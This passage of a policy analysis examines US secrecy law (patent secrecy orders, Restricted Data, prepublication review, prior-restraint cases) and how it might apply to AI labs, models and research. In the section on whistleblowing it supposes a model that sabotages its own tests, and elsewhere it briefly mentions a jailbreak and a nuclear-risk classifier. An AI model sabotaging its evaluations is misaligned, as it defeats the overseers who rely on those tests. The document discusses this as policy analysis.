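The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 orders a year from some 600,000 applications, which matches 2020 but is far too low for 2024. The only available figures for fiscal 2025 come from a video transcript, *Your patent sucks*, which reports 18 new orders on private inventors and 6,543 orders in force altogether.

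An AI lab that applied for a patent today would be unlikely to receive a secrecy order, unless agencies began to treat training methods as sensitive. If it did receive one, it might wait years for a patent, because each order lasts up to a year and agencies can renew it repeatedly. The lab could ask the Patent Office to withdraw the order or permit some disclosures, but the office would forward the request to a defense agency to decide. The Patent Office expects about five requests for withdrawal a year.

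#### Compensation and ways to avoid an order

The Act lets inventors seek compensation from the agency that requested the order, and sue for it. In 1980, Davida testified at a House hearing on *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, and a House report that year called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", as Nestor recounts. Compensation depends on whether the invention was patentable. A lab might also struggle to prove how much it had lost, since it could not offer the secret method to customers and see what they would pay.

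Inventors may gain little even when the government lifts a secrecy order. FAS's *Invention Secrecy 2018* reports that the Patent Office had no record of later patents for any of the inventions it released from secrecy that year. By the time a lab could patent its training method, competitors might have discovered it independently or moved on to something better.

A lab can avoid the Act's screening by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. It can also publish the method before applying. In 1979, the NSA's director said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, so the lab could still protect its method in the United States. It might lose the chance to patent it in China and some European countries, which have stricter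 rules on earlier publication.

A lab can avoid a patent secrecy order by not applying for a patent. If Congress added a similar rule to an AI reporting law, labs could not avoid it so easily, because every method described in a mandatory report would be at risk of a secrecy order. Labs would then have good reason to publish their methods before reporting them, which would reveal those methods to foreign competitors.

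## Restricted Data and the Department of Energy's treatment of private research

A lab that takes no government money, receives no classified briefings and files no patent applications can keep its research mostly outside Executive Order 13526. The same precautions would not protect nuclear research, because the Atomic Energy Act can make a private company's discovery secret as soon as the company makes it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and the Harrigan amendment both treat the nuclear rules as a possible model for AI.

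### What the Act covers

The 1954 Act, which Quist quotes, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data belongs to that category unless officials have formally declassified it or moved it to another category. People call it "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret without any official deciding to make it so. Someone still has to determine whether a particular fact fits the definition, but in theory that person only recognizes that the fact is already secret.

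| | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order, which a president can replace | An act of Congress |
| What makes it secret | An authorized official's decision | Its subject |
| Private research | Only if the government owns, produces or controls it | Covered, whoever produced it |
| How secrecy ends | On a set date or event, or by an official's decision | Only by a formal decision to release it |
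| Last appeal within the government | An interagency panel, then the president | The Energy Department |

The difference between the Atomic Energy Act and executive orders on classification matters most to private researchers. Unlike the Act, President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying research that was independent of the government and its secrets, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes the order in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

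Officials can release Restricted Data only if they find that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". They can also move information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as storage locations, into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. They could not move it back to Restricted Data until Congress changed the law in the defense act for fiscal 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data*.

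### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

A bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have controlled technical information about atomic energy but left basic research free. Quist recounts that one witness told senators the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The final Act covered nearly everything known about atomic energy, including basic research.

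Such strict control disrupted little private business because the government already controlled every stage from uranium mining to finished weapons and owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country.

By 1954, companies wanted to build nuclear power plants, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The 1954 Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data but made the data easier to release. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the nuclear program, could publish information only if this would not adversely affect defense and security. The 1954 Act let the AEC accept some risk, as long as it was not "undue," and told it to keep reviewing what it could declassify.

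The 1954 Act did not expressly let companies use Restricted Data for commercial purposes, so in 1955 the AEC used its administrative powers to create access permits. A company with a permit could see secrets useful for civilian nuclear energy. The AEC also widened access by introducing the L clearance.

Quist writes that information the government declassified between 1955 and 1978 sometimes helped other countries toward nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's 1974 nuclear test added to concern about this, and in 1981 Congress allowed the Energy Department to restrict some already declassified information.

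### The Energy Department's regulation

The Energy Department inherited the AEC's authority over nuclear secrets in 1977. It issued its main regulation on them, 10 CFR part 1045, two decades later and rewrote it in 2018. The section *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires that new information fit the statutory definition and that its unauthorized release be reasonably likely to cause undue risk. These conditions make classification seem less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests.

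The department's Director of Classification decides whether information qualifies as Restricted Data. The director considers whether knowledgeable people could easily work it out, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or the economy. As under Executive Order 13526, officials cannot classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, or when there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified.

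The director starts from a list of presumptions. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are presumed to be Restricted Data. Mathematics, physics, engineering and other basic science are presumed to be unclassified, as is most civilian reactor technology, except for uranium enrichment.

Quist doubts that the Act gives officials this much discretion, because if the law itself makes information secret, an official should have to declassify it formally instead of declining to classify it. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, keeps part of the older idea by presuming that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director decides. The rule applies to anyone who generates such information, so a chemist who found a new way to enrich uranium would be expected to protect it before anyone in government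 had seen it.

#### Private information

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice can omit all details. The department adopted these safeguards after public interest groups criticized the idea of private Restricted Data, according to the newsletter Secrecy News (2001).

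These safeguards are hard to reconcile with the presumption that new information is classified. Either a private discovery becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs, or it is born secret under the Act and the signature only confirms its status. A cautious company that was unsure whether its discovery was classified would protect it while waiting for an answer, and could lose months even if it turned out not to be.

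In May 2026, the Department of Energy tried to make part 1045 expire after five years unless officials renewed it, through a rule titled *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The department withdrew the rule after receiving adverse comments, but a parallel proposal is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If part 1045 expired, the Act would still keep nuclear secrets from becoming public. But private researchers could be worse off, because the requirements for the Secretary's signature and a public notice come from the regulation.

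### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form, which separates the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need from the heavier ones. In the mid-to-late 1960s, four American companies with access permits were doing private research on centrifuges. According to Quist's brief account, the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to stop, and all four did. They lost their research programs and any business they had hoped to build on them. Quist does not describe what happened to their papers, patents or staff.

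The access permits probably weakened the companies' position, since the companies had already accepted the government's terms in exchange for seeing its secrets. A lab with a facility clearance would be in a similar position if officials asked it to stop a line of research, because it could lose its classified contracts if it refused.

The government was more lenient about newer methods of enrichment. Notices from 1967 and 1972 let researchers work openly on methods other than centrifuges and gaseous diffusion until their research showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material.

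### KMS Fusion

KMS Fusion, a private company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried to produce energy by firing lasers at tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel. Its leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, described the company's dealings with the AEC to a historian of nuclear secrecy in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008). Brueckner had been a consultant at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how a hydrogen bomb compresses its fuel. In 1968, the AEC sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union. French, Italian and Soviet scientists were already using lasers to heat fusion fuel.

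Brueckner then got an AEC grant to study laser fusion. He expected his computer model to show a laser vaporizing the surface of a pellet. In the model, the pellet also imploded, which compressed the fuel and produced large numbers of neutrons, a sign of fusion.

This result seems to have moved Brueckner's work from an unclassified subject to a classified one. The Atomic Energy Commission's *WNP-28 Classification Bulletin* (1969) treated heating an isolated mass of fuel with a focused energy source as unclassified, but using the inertia of surrounding matter to compress the fuel as Secret. Brueckner had set out to study heating, so he could not easily have known in advance that his results would be classified. In 1969, AEC security officials told him that they were and that he had to stop.

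Brueckner and Keeve Siegel, who headed the parent company KMS Industries, appealed to the AEC's leaders. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually let the company go ahead. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the AEC had been strict but fair. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time are less friendly.

#### Staff, papers and patents

The company employed about 40 scientists, and Brueckner turned away many others. His papers suggest that staff had to be American citizens who had never worked on military lasers, though he did not remember these rules. The second rule would have excluded some of the people with the most relevant experience.

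Secrecy also put the company at a disadvantage in publishing. In 1972, scientists at Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, published a paper on laser compression in the journal *Nature*. Brueckner, who had no warning, was upset because classification had kept him from publishing similar points earlier. KMS Fusion announced in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons, but details of its method remained classified.

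The AEC's director of classification had advised Brueckner to apply for patents to protect his position. Brueckner filed one application in July 1970 and received the patent in October 1981, although secrecy may not explain the whole delay. Wellerstein thinks at most about half a dozen of the company's patents were ever made public. Brueckner assigned his patents to the company and never made money from them.

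The business failed mainly because the physics was harder than expected. Early on, the company underestimated the laser energy it needed by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left in 1974, and Siegel died the next year while testifying to Congress.

KMS Fusion was only partly a private case, because the AEC had paid for Brueckner's early calculations. A Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the government's ideas. Brueckner denied this but accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb might have influenced his designs.

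### SILEX

The SILEX process enriches uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001, the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data. The notice in the Federal Register (2001) does not identify those elements. Quist describes this as the first classification under the new rule for private information.

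An Energy Department official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest it. The owners had a commercial reason to cooperate, because the company could have lost its most promising customer by fighting the American government over secrecy. The United States and Australia had signed an agreement in May 2000 to help bring the technology to the American market, according to Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*.

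The business survived, and General Electric later licensed the technology and agreed to pay royalties of up to 12%, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. In October 2025, the process reached level 6 on the Energy Department's nine-level technology readiness scale. It was still not in commercial use 24 years after it was classified, though much of the delay is probably due to the difficulty of enriching uranium with lasers.

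Classification did not stop all publication about the SILEX uranium enrichment process either. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* describes a Los Alamos paper that gave some new details. Government scientists published on both laser fusion and laser enrichment while private companies were under secrecy rules. A national laboratory might likewise get permission to publish sooner than an AI lab could.

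The Federation of American Scientists calls SILEX the "rarest of birds" because the government classified information it did not own. But Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office, told the federation that he knew of at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology. He added that officials had long been telling private researchers that their work needed a review. Formal classifications may therefore be rare partly because researchers usually cooperate before officials need to use their full powers.

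The owners of SILEX and the centrifuge companies complied, and KMS Fusion negotiated, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced them. According to Quist, the government has gone to court only once to control Restricted Data held by an unwilling private party, in *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

### Nuclear secrets in AI models

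*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, argues that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone about to violate it. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had worked out the answer from public sources.

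In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson expect the legal risk to grow as AI models approach the abilities of a physics student like Phillips.

They also think that a developer's own warnings could count against it. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks. Prosecutors could cite such a statement to show that a company had reason to expect harm. This would discourage labs from warning the public, because a lab that said nothing about the danger might be legally safer.

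#### Open and closed models

Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models whose weights anyone can download and closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. If the public could extract nuclear secrets from downloadable weights, the whole model might be Restricted Data, or just the weights that store those secrets. The company can filter a closed model's answers, so Restricted Data might include only the outputs.

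The distinction makes practical sense but is less convincing legally. The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by how easily the public can get it. A weapon design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data, so a design stored in the weights of a closed model might be too. Separating the weights that store the design from the rest would be difficult, since a neural network usually spreads what it learns across many weights that serve other purposes. Officials might have to classify the whole model, and then the lab's uncleared engineers could not lawfully work on it.

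Classification would probably come too late to contain an open model, because the government could not realistically recover the downloaded copies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD)*, an unauthorized release does not automatically declassify information, so everyone who had downloaded the model could be holding Restricted Data.

The developer would have some defenses. Officials must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, so a developer whose model repeated a physics textbook should be safe. If a model's answer counts as privately generated information, the developer could also argue that it was not Restricted Data until the Secretary of Energy classified it. But the developer would be relying on a regulation that the Energy Department can change, against prosecutors relying on the Act.

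Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for testing models. A few large labs can settle such questions privately with officials, but smaller developers may not know whom to ask. Zhang and Henderson also suspect that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may be better to concentrate on the later steps toward a weapon than on the information.

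### Government tests of Anthropic's models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it does not publish the results. The NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information.

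The public therefore does not know which questions the NNSA asked, how the models answered or which answers were right. This secrecy is justified because a test report that marked the correct parts of a model's bomb design would help anyone who wanted to build the bomb. Officials also cannot comment on answers that users post online, because the Energy Department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in public sources.

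A lab that tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons on its own would take a legal risk. If the model produced an accurate and previously secret weapon design, the transcript might be Restricted Data that nobody in the office had permission to read. The lab's staff might not recognize the problem, because they would lack the classified knowledge to tell an accurate design from a plausible mistake.

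The tests have still led to a useful safeguard. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the national laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. The NNSA could help build it without telling Anthropic's engineers everything it knew about weapons. But outsiders still have to trust what the NNSA and Anthropic say about how dangerous the underlying models are.

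### Whether a similar law could cover AI research

Protecting nuclear secrets that turn up in AI models requires no new legal category. A law that made AI research itself born secret would go much further, since it could classify a lab's training methods even if they had nothing to do with weapons.

#### Defining the subject

Congress defined Restricted Data by naming a type of weapon and a few materials, but the dangerous part of AI research would be harder to name. A law covering all data about training advanced models would also cover university courses and routine engineering at ordinary software companies. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would identify the largest systems but miss an important method discovered on a small one.

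Congress also struggled to separate basic science from technical information in 1946, and it passed a law that controlled both. Supporters could cite that law as a precedent for acting despite the difficulty, but doing the same for AI would restrict mathematics and computer science that people use for many other purposes. The Energy Department's own regulation, by contrast, presumes that mathematics is unclassified.

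The rule for new enrichment methods is a more promising approach. Under a similar rule, researchers could work openly on a training method until tests showed that it would greatly reduce the cost of building a frontier model. Classification would then depend on evidence, and most research would remain unrestricted. However, a uranium enrichment method can take decades to develop, while a lab might test a training method on a small model one week and on a large one the next. The researchers might already have published the method by the time anyone recognized its importance.

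#### Materials and computing power

According to Quist, General Groves testified in 1945 that the hardest part of the Manhattan Project was obtaining the uranium or plutonium, and that building the bomb was easier. A country that steals a weapon design still needs that material, so nuclear secrecy does not have to be perfect.

AI has a partial equivalent in advanced chips and the electricity to run them. Governments can restrict chip exports, but companies make and sell the chips in large numbers for ordinary commercial uses. Someone who steals a finished model also avoids the cost of training it, and needs much less computing power to run it than training it took.

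Enrichment provides the best argument for the analogy, because a better enrichment method weakens the second barrier. Laser Focus World cites reports warning that SILEX could make it significantly easier for more countries to get nuclear weapons. A training method that halved the computing power needed for a frontier model would similarly weaken the barrier of scarce chips. If the government can classify a private method that makes uranium easier to enrich, it has a similar reason to classify one that makes powerful AI cheaper to build.

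The comparison no longer holds after a leak. Someone who stole the details of SILEX would still have to build specialized lasers and a plant, while a rival AI lab could try a stolen training method on computers it already owned. Secrecy would therefore be more valuable for the AI method than for SILEX, but a single leak would also do more damage.

#### What is already public

Nuclear secrecy had an unusual early advantage. According to Quist, essentially all American information about atomic energy originated inside the Manhattan Project, and for many years afterward most of it came from Atomic Energy Commission facilities. Other military technology often came from private companies that wanted to sell it to the government. Modern AI developed more like this other technology, through companies and universities that published much of their work.

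A new law could not make those publications secret again. Even the nuclear regulation does not let officials classify new information in a previously declassified field once that information has spread widely in open publications. Other countries can also make their own discoveries. Seaborg argued in 1965 that "science cannot for long be kept under lock and key", because other countries had their own scientists and uranium. Chinese companies and universities already train frontier models.

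Supporters of secrecy could, however, protect only the newest methods, many of which labs already keep as trade secrets. In 1940, physicists withheld important papers before the government asked them to, and the unpublished measurement on graphite may have changed the course of the German program. If AI progress is fast enough, even a few months of secrecy could matter. But such a short delay might not justify a permanent system, especially if each secret method soon became obsolete.

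#### How many people would need access

Few private organizations deal with Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) calls the number "very small" and lists only companies with access permits and those working on isotope separation. KMS Fusion could apply strict rules to its roughly 40 scientists, but a frontier lab would have to apply them to hundreds or thousands of people, many of them foreign citizens whom the present rules would exclude.

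Secrecy could also slow research. The physicist Leo Szilard testified in 1945 that strict compartmentalization had prevented American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for atomic bombs. British scientists, who could share information more freely, reached that conclusion and passed it on in 1941. Szilard believed that, without the delay, the United States would most likely have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. He strongly opposed compartmentalization and may have overstated its effect, but he had seen the problem from inside the project.

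People who want to slow AI development might welcome such delays, but they are a serious drawback for those who want secrecy to preserve an American lead.

Congress loosened the nuclear rules after only eight years because companies needed the information to build a civilian industry. A civilian AI industry already exists, so an AI law would have to restrict methods that companies use every day.

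## What classification does to a lab's publications

The government can try to stop a researcher from publishing because the information is classified, or because the researcher has signed a secrecy agreement. If the researcher has signed nothing, the government has to overcome the First Amendment, and American courts rarely let it. An agreement is much easier to enforce, and it can cover writing that contains no secrets. Two co-authors could therefore have very different rights if only one had a clearance.

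### What cleared researchers sign

The U.S. government's standard nondisclosure agreement for classified information is *Standard Form 312*. Niemeyer (2021), in the federal appeals court ruling *Edgar v. Haines*, describes the signer's central promise as never to divulge classified information without authorization. The promise applies for life. The signer also acknowledges that a leak may violate several criminal laws, and assigns to the government any royalties from disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement.

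People who need access to compartmented intelligence also sign Standard Form 4414, which requires prepublication review, meaning the government reviews a text before its author may publish it. They must submit anything, explicitly including fiction, that contains or purports to contain such intelligence or that describes the activities behind it.

Agencies add their own rules, which Niemeyer summarizes.

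| Agency | What authors must submit | Target for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence, on subjects where the author had access to classified information | 30 days, or longer for complex texts |
| Defense Department | Official department information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to it | 10 working days for papers, 30 for books |
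| NSA | Anything the author is not sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |

The Defense Department's rule could matter most to AI labs because it also covers contractors. It defines official information to include anything that "relates to information in the custody and control" of the department. If a lab gave the Pentagon a report on a training method and a cleared employee later wrote a paper on the same method, a cautious official could argue that the paper related to the department's copy of the report. The report would not normally make the method classified, but the employee might still have to wait for a review. Reviewers also look for export-controlled and other protected information, so they could ask for cuts even to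 an unclassified paper.

### Snepp v. United States

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held that he had broken his agreement, and awarded the government all his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

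The majority reasoned that the CIA knows more than any one officer about which details could expose a source. The agency's director had testified that Snepp's book and similar ones had led some foreign sources to stop working with the agency and had made others nervous. Three justices dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to keep secrets and that the government had admitted Snepp's book revealed none.

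An author who submits a text for review is in a stronger position. The majority expected the agency to ask a court for an injunction if the author and the reviewers could not agree on cuts.

The Justice Department has also read *Snepp* as having limits. In an opinion on the International Communications Agency's broad review rules, it concluded that courts would often refuse to enforce them, especially against personal opinions from people without regular access to classified information. This might help a lab researcher who attended one classified briefing and later wrote a general essay on AI policy. It would help less if the researcher had signed Form 4414 and wrote about the subject of the briefing.

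Unlike Snepp, a lab employee works for a private company. The Supreme Court stressed the unusual trust that comes with a CIA post, so a researcher could argue that the decision fits an AI lab poorly. But the Court also relied on the agreement Snepp had signed, and a cleared researcher would have signed one too.

### Edgar v. Haines

In 2019, five former officials sued the four agencies in the table over prepublication review, alleging that it could take far longer than the targets. The CIA took 11 months to review a book by Melvin Goodman, and the Defense Department took about seven months to review one by Mark Fallon. Richard Immerman waited six months for a decision on his history of the CIA and then appealed. He eventually published about 80% of what reviewers had first removed.

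The process also affected what these authors chose to write. Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence official, accepted cuts he thought were unjustified because he wanted to avoid further delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. Fallon turned down offers to write opinion pieces.

The appeals court upheld the system in 2021. Niemeyer wrote that the authors, by signing the agreements, had given up their right to challenge the requirement to submit their work. The court did not decide whether any particular review had taken too long, because the plaintiffs had challenged the system as a whole. The Reporters Committee's *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)* describes a brief in which press groups argued that *Snepp* should not govern a review system that has since become so sprawling. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar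 v. Haines*.

The worst delays in the case involved books, and a short research paper should take less time. But even a two-month delay could matter in AI, because a paper about a flaw in a lab's newest model might appear after the lab had replaced that model.

### Leaving a lab or warning the public

A cleared safety researcher might resign because she thinks her lab is ignoring evidence that a model sabotages its own tests. If the evidence is unclassified, her secrecy agreement does not forbid her to describe it, although she may still have to submit what she writes for review. If officials have lawfully classified the evidence, she cannot describe it publicly, even after resigning.

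A leak by someone else would not free a researcher with a clearance to discuss classified results. Niemeyer explains that agencies can stop former officials from repeating classified information that is already public, because readers may take their words as confirmation. If a test result leaked, the researcher who ran the test could not even say it was accurate, though a journalist with no clearance could discuss it.

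The penalty in *Snepp* was the loss of profits, so it would barely affect someone with a clearance who published a free blog post. She would still risk prosecution if the post revealed classified information. A court could also order her to submit future writing for review before publication, as one did with Snepp. Losing her clearance could end her chances of similar work elsewhere.

Federal whistleblower procedures let people take some classified concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, who can investigate but cannot share the secrets with the public. The procedures are meant mainly for misconduct in government programs, so they may not cover a private lab's decision to use a risky model. A lab that wants its safety researchers to be able to speak openly has a good reason to leave some of them uncleared.

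### When the author has signed nothing

The government normally needs a court order to stop an uncleared author from publishing. Such an order is a prior restraint, meaning it forbids speech in advance, and courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested a narrow exception for information such as the location of troops in wartime.

In 1971, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused. Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only one other justice joined. Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." The history was still classified, but the newspapers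 had never promised to keep it secret.

### United States v. The Progressive

Eight years later, a court did stop a publication. In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of a draft article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

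Warren (1979), the trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted an injunction that March. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but found that it contained vital ideas that were not public and could help "a medium size nation to move faster" toward the weapon. He reasoned that a later court could correct him if he was wrong to stop the article, whereas wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

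Warren gave several reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. The papers described events at least three years old, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. Congress had also passed a specific law against communicating Restricted Data. He called this law the most vital difference, but concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction even without it.

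He read "immediate" generously, since a country that learned from the article would still have needed a large weapons industry. He acknowledged that intelligent and patriotic experts disagreed completely about the danger. Before issuing the injunction, he offered the two sides mediation by a panel of cleared scientists, media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge.

Secrecy made it hard for the magazine to defend itself. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they did not want to sign secrecy agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended closed hearings, but could not tell their clients what they had heard. When the magazine asked the judge to lift the injunction, he responded with a classified opinion that the defendants could not read, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online guide to the First Amendment.

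The courts never made a final ruling on the injunction because the information came out elsewhere. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that disclosed the secret, and the government gave up the case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, consists of the single word "dismissed." The magazine published Morland's article in November.

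The case does not bind other courts, but it could worry an AI lab. Zhang and Henderson point out that once the judge found the information potentially harmful, he inferred that the magazine had reason to expect harm. A lab that published a model's answer about nuclear weapons could face the same reasoning.

### Source code as speech

Labs also publish code, which courts treat less consistently than ordinary writing. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He wanted to publish both a paper and the source code. A trial court ruled in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996) that source code was speech and that the licensing rules restrained it.

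Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the appeals court in *Bernstein* did not extend the First Amendment protection it gave source code to object code, the version that a machine runs. By analogy, they expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but probably not model weights. Commercial research might also get less protection than academic research. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

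Since then, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including software for making untraceable guns. The government might therefore find it easier to stop a lab from releasing its training code than from publishing a paper that explains the same method. This difference may matter less as AI gets better at programming. If a rival could use a model to turn the paper into working code, publishing the paper would reveal almost as much as releasing the code.

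### Why classifying AI research would be a prior restraint

Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research is good policy, so their doubts that it would survive in court are worth taking seriously. Scher works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty that would ban some research altogether.

Mark and Scher contrast classification with a licensing system for releasing models. Courts can accept a license requirement that affects speech if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, have to justify a refusal and are subject to judicial review. Mark and Scher call a classification system that forbids researchers to publish their findings a classic prior restraint. It would have to pass the much stricter Pentagon Papers test. The restraint would begin when the government enforced the classification, for example by asking a court to block a paper.

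Congress could add deadlines and appeals to a classification system, which would make it fairer. It would still restrict research because of its content.

#### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher also argue that no agency has the power to start such a system on its own. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so AI would almost certainly count as a major question.

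The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to support its 2023 executive order on AI, would be a weak substitute. It helps the president secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would let a president use it to restrict research.

They also want Congress to exempt the new system from ordinary rulemaking procedures. Approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take up to 208 days, and an agency might need new approval each time it changed its questions. Military and emergency exceptions could shorten some of the other steps.

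Officials can already classify research that the government owns or controls, and they can impose secrecy orders on patent applications, so the claim that no agency has standing authority to classify sensitive AI research is too broad. The claim is much stronger for private research that the government did not fund and the lab has not tried to patent. A new law would help the government in court, as the Atomic Energy Act did in 1979, but it could not override the First Amendment.

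### What evidence a court would want

Mark and Scher expect a restraint on AI research to survive in court only if there is "hard evidence" of danger. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known in 1979, but in September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint for a speculative risk, even an existential one.

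Mark and Scher are more hopeful about licensing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar an advocacy group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the organizations planned an imminent attack on the United States. They think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons, though some courts may find loss of control over AI too abstract. But the Court applied a lower standard in *Holder* than the Pentagon Papers test, so the ruling would not be enough to uphold a classification system.

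The cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 give the government its best example of a disclosure that could justify a court order against publication. If someone planned to publish a working attack, officials could demonstrate it to a judge, identify the systems at risk, and ask for an order that lasted only until the owners had replaced those systems. The damage from publication might well be irreparable, because nobody can make stolen messages secret again.

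A paper on how to train a model that finds such flaws would be harder to stop. The government would have to show that the method produces this ability, that a hostile group could use it soon, and that the group would not get it some other way. Measurements of AI's growing role in research can help estimate how quickly the technology might advance, but they would not prove these points because they do not connect a particular paper to a particular harm.

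Under Stewart's test, the government would probably lose most cases about training methods, because he required near certainty of harm. It might win some under the reasoning in *The Progressive*, since a method that cut the cost of training tenfold could help another country develop AI faster. A judge who followed that decision might accept convincing proof that an AI ability is dangerous and that the paper would help spread it, even if AI had not yet caused a disaster.

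Much of this proof might come from classified tests. A lab's uncleared researchers could then be in Morland's position, unable to see the evidence against their own paper. They might have good answers to it. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic looked at the same Fable jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

An agency can also avoid a court case by asking authors to cooperate. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong methods of encryption, a subject the NSA had largely had to itself. The agency worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, and that open research would expose weaknesses in American ones. Its director, Bobby Inman, began making these arguments in public, which was unusual for the head of a secretive agency.

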